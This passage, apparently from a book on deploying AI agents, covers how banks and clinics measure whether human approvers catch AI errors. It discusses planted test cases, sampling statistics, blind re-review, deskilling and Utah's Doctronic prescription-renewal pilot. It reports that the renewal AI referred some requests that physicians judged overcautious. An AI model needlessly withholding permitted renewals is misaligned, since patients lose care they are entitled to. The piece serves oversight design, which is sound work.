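A contract can settle who pays for the agent's errors, but the clinic still has to find out how many of them its physicians catch. The rejection rate is a poor measure of the review because a careful approver and a careless one can have the same rate. The officer who confirmed 990 of 1,000 refusals, for example, could have been either. Managers may be tempted to use the rate anyway, since approval software usually counts rejections.

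### What the rejection rate leaves out

As in the cost rule for review, let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate. The share of drafts that the approver stops or changes is then

p·c + (1−p)·f

The table shows three invented banks whose officers all stop 2% of drafts.

| Drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Stopped, out of 1,000 | Wrong drafts that go out |
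| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20 | 80 |
| 0% | none to catch | 2% | 20 | 0 |

The first bank's officers make no mistakes, the second's miss four errors in five, and the third's reject only good drafts. A change in the rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 4% to 2% after the bank installs a new model, the model may have improved, or the officers may have started to trust it too much. A rejection target would make things worse, because officers could meet it by rejecting good drafts.

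Pan argues in The Business Times that banks need evidence of where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. To get that evidence, a bank has to know the right answer in at least some cases.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a draft that the deployer deliberately makes wrong and puts in the approver's normal queue. The bank could take closed loan files, change the names, and count an insurance payout as income in some and leave out an existing debt in others.

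If the officers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 75%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because 60 is a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the likely range for a measured rate ĉ from n cases:

(ĉ + z²/2n ± z·√(ĉ(1−ĉ)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With ĉ = 0.75 and n = 60, the result is 0.735 ± 0.107, or about 63% to 84%. The bank would need roughly 290 planted errors to narrow the margin to about five points either way. It would need about 150 before a fall from 75% to 60%, and 150 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

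Those numbers take time to collect. If one file in 50 is a test, an officer who reviews 32 files a day takes about 94 working days to see 60 tests. A bank should therefore pool its officers' results rather than rank individuals on a dozen cases each.

Once the bank knows the catch rate, the rejection rate becomes useful. If R is the rejection rate on real drafts, rearranging the earlier formula gives

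p = (R − f) / (c − f)

If officers stop 4% of real drafts and 1% of correct ones, a catch rate of 75% implies that about 4.1% of drafts are wrong and that about 10 in every 1,000 drafts go out wrong. At the ends of the interval, that number is 18 for a catch rate of 63% and 6 for a catch rate of 84%. The bank can measure how often officers stop correct drafts by also planting drafts that it knows are correct.

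The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Officers who catch all 30 missing signatures and 15 of 30 miscounted payouts also score 45 out of 60, but they would miss the bakery's payout half the time. The bank should report the results for each type of error separately and build its test set from errors that customers, auditors or later checks have found.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which probably makes them easier to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If 0.4% of the bank's real drafts are wrong, planting an error in one file in 50 raises the share of wrong drafts sixfold, to about 2.4%.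 The officers therefore probably catch a larger share of errors during the test than they would without it. This is also a reason to keep planting errors permanently, since it may keep the officers more alert.

### Keeping planted cases away from customers and patients

Airports have tested baggage screeners in this way for decades. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener presses a button to report the threat, the software identifies it as fake and removes it so the screener can check the actual bag. It also notifies screeners when they miss one. Because the inserted weapon is only an image, missing it can't let anything dangerous onto a plane.

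A loan draft or a message to a patient is different, because approval normally sets off a real action. The gate's fingerprint check won't help, since the officer really did approve that exact content. A deployer needs separate safeguards:

- Use invented people or heavily altered closed cases, and never add an error to a live file.
- Store a test marker where the approver can't see it, and have the release component refuse every marked case. As a second barrier, use an account or address that can't receive anything.
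- Route all the contact details to the test team. A physician who notices the tightness on the stairs may telephone the patient or send an ambulance instead of rejecting the draft.
- Reveal the test as soon as the approver has answered, and keep the case out of medical records, credit files and reports to regulators.
- Suspend testing when urgent cases are waiting.
- Have one person check each day that every planted case has stopped at the gate.

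Approvers should know that the tests happen, but not which cases are tests. If managers punish every miss, approvers may protect themselves by stopping any doubtful case. That would raise their catch rate, but also their false-rejection rate.

Planted cases test only whether reviewers catch errors in the cases they see. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners could do well on projected images and still miss something under a passenger's clothes. Similarly, if an agent records a £120,000 loan as £12,000, the loan may never reach the officer who could catch the error. The bank should also test its approval triggers, using a copy of the whole system with no connection to real payments.

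### Second reviews, outcomes and review times

A deployer can plant only the errors that somebody has thought of. To find others, it can have a second officer review a random sample of approved cases. This review should be blind, so the officer gets each file in her normal queue and doesn't know that a colleague has approved it. She is more likely to find a new problem if she works from the documents without the agent's draft. A third person can then settle any disagreement, since the second officer may be wrong.

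If officers approve 960 drafts and a blind review of 100 finds two wrong, the best estimate is that about 19 of the 960 are wrong, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 67. The estimate is probably too low, because the second officer tends to miss the same hard errors as the first. Reviewing a sample of rejected drafts in the same way gives an estimate of the false-rejection rate on real cases.

Later outcomes don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but they take time to appear and can be ambiguous. A borrower with a sound loan can fall ill and default, and a patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, so outcomes are most useful when reviewed in groups. The clinic could count how many patients with an approved message about reflux received a heart diagnosis within 30 days, then have a physician reread those conversations. Any pattern the physician finds can be used to design the next set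 of planted errors.

Review times are easy to collect, but their average isn't very informative. An officer who averages nine minutes might spend five on a simple file and 20 on a complicated one, or nine on both. The second pattern suggests that he isn't adjusting his effort to the case. The bank should judge difficulty from facts such as the number of accounts and whether the documents conflict, because the agent's confidence may be wrong. It can then send the fastest approvals of difficult files for blind review.

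### Loss of skill among approvers

An approver who rarely does the underlying work may gradually lose the skill to do it, and therefore to notice when a draft is wrong. In medicine, most of the concern about this comes from one study of colonoscopies, examinations in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at these centres performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

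A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired. He also doubted that experienced doctors would lose their skills in three months. After AI was introduced, the detection rate with it was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so something besides skill may have changed, such as the workload or the patients. But the figures would also fit a loss of skill that AI only partly offset.

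Three months of data from one kind of examination can't establish whether relying on AI erodes skill in general, but a deployer can check its own staff at little expense. The bank could have each officer assess one file in 20 from the raw documents, without an AI draft, and compare the results from year to year. These cases would also give the officers practice. Approvers are probably at greater risk of losing skill than the Polish doctors, who still carried out every colonoscopy themselves.

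### Relaxing approval in stages

If the tests go well, a deployer can move from approving every case to reviewing samples, and later to reviewing only exceptions. Before it relaxes anything, it should write down the conditions for returning to stricter review, because managers who are already saving money from the change will be reluctant to agree to them later. The table gives an invented plan for the lending bank.

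| Stage | What officers review before release | Move on if | Go back if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every case | All drafts | At most 1% of 1,000 drafts are wrong, none seriously | Does not apply, but a serious error stops the chain |
| Samples | A random 10%, plus drafts that meet a trigger | The error rate stays below 1% for a year | Four of any 100 sampled drafts are wrong, or one serious error goes out |
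| Exceptions | Drafts that meet a trigger, plus a random 2% | This is the last stage | The same conditions apply |

Even if n cases contain no serious error, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a thousand drafts without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 15 serious errors a month when the chain produces 240 drafts a day.

Random checks also take time to reveal a problem. In the second stage, officers check 24 random drafts a day and fill a batch of 100 in about four days. Suppose the share of wrong drafts jumps from 1% to 4%. If officers catch every error in the sample, they have a 57% chance of finding the four errors in the first batch that send the bank back to full review. If they catch 75%, the chance drops to 35%, so the catch rate matters even more once most drafts go out unseen. During those four days, about 900 drafts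 go out without random review, about 36 of them wrong. A threshold below four errors would reveal problems sooner but cause more false alarms, and the bank would already have about one a year with a threshold of four.

Returning to full review also requires enough officers. Reviewing all 240 drafts a day takes seven or eight, while reviewing a 10% sample takes one. A bank that has kept just one officer would have to slow the chain to about 32 drafts a day to review them all, so it should decide in advance which applicants would wait. It also has to check that the law allows unreviewed decisions of this kind.

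### Utah's pilot of prescription renewals

Utah has planned this kind of relaxation for real patients. In January 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. These include drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. State and federal law don't technically let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

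The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle, and the system checks a national network for a newer prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

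| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% each month |

Other accounts of the plan differ. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and then 10% of later ones. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the 10% sample begins in phase two. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 medicines averages little more than one patient per medicine. Even if none of the 250 had a serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Rare errors would also take a long time to appear in the final 5% sample. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious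 error in one in 1,000, the sample would include an error about every 20 months.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the company must show consistent safety before each new phase. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which gives patients some protection, but neither Doctronic nor its critics can tell in advance which results would prevent the next phase.

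Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, Fierce Healthcare reported. The results published in May cover the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. The other 9% went to a second physician because the first wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the remaining 28% to a physician, who thought this was right in 69% of cases and overcautious in the rest.

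At that rate, the AI would recommend 720 renewals in a thousand requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would still lack support from either physician. The AI would be too cautious in about 87 of the 280 requests it didn't renew.

The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A blind review of the renewals that the first physician approved might have found errors. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging if they read each case carefully, but reviewers who approved nearly everything would also agree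 with the AI and with each other.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident to the state, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers did find weaknesses that someone trying to abuse the system could exploit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it would measure most of them in later phases.

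The strongest local opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot at once. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made a similar argument in May. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason in phase one, but not in the later phases, when prescriptions go out before the review. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

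The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, focused on those later phases. It argued in June that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that the tool is safe to use alone. It also warned that clinicians who rely on AI may develop automation bias. Before the state reduces physician review, it wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including on whether the tool misses clinically significant problems. Testers could gather some of this evidence by planting errors. For example, they could submit a renewal request from an invented patient who takes spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, and who hasn't had a blood test for two years. If the AI recommended the renewal, the testers would see whether the physician stopped it.

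The name on a renewal may also be weaker evidence of human approval in the later phases. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, the state won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. The waiver is fair to clinicians who never see the case, but it confirms that the named prescriber won't always have approved the renewal.

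Utah is meanwhile extending the experiment. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### New versions and new tasks

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its refusals overcautious. That might help patients, but the physicians would not have reviewed the changed system. If, in every 1,000 requests, it approved the 87 that physicians thought had been refused overcautiously, but also 10 of the 193 they thought had been refused correctly, patients would get 10 renewals they shouldn't. The 91% agreement rate wouldn't reflect these errors because it was measured before the change.

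A deployer should therefore test again after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. It can start by running the new version on a fixed set of old cases with known answers, which takes hours and puts nobody at risk. It should then go back to approving every case until the new version meets the original conditions. For a minor change, a few hundred cases may be enough. Contracts should require vendors to announce changes so that the deployer knows when to test.

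The approvers also need a new test after a model update. A better model may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to see. If an update cuts the share of wrong drafts from 4% to 2% and the catch rate falls from 75% to 50%, 10 in every 1,000 drafts still go out wrong. The approvers' rejection rate would also fall, and a manager might take that as proof that the bank could safely review less.

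A new task needs the same treatment even if the software hasn't changed. Doctronic left out injectable drugs at first and hopes to add some once it has shown that the system is safe. Results for blood-pressure tablets are weak evidence about diabetes injections, which have different doses and warning signs. The physicians should review every renewal of a new medicine at first, even if they now check only a sample of renewals for older ones. The lending bank should do the same when its chain starts to assess fishing boats as well as bakeries.
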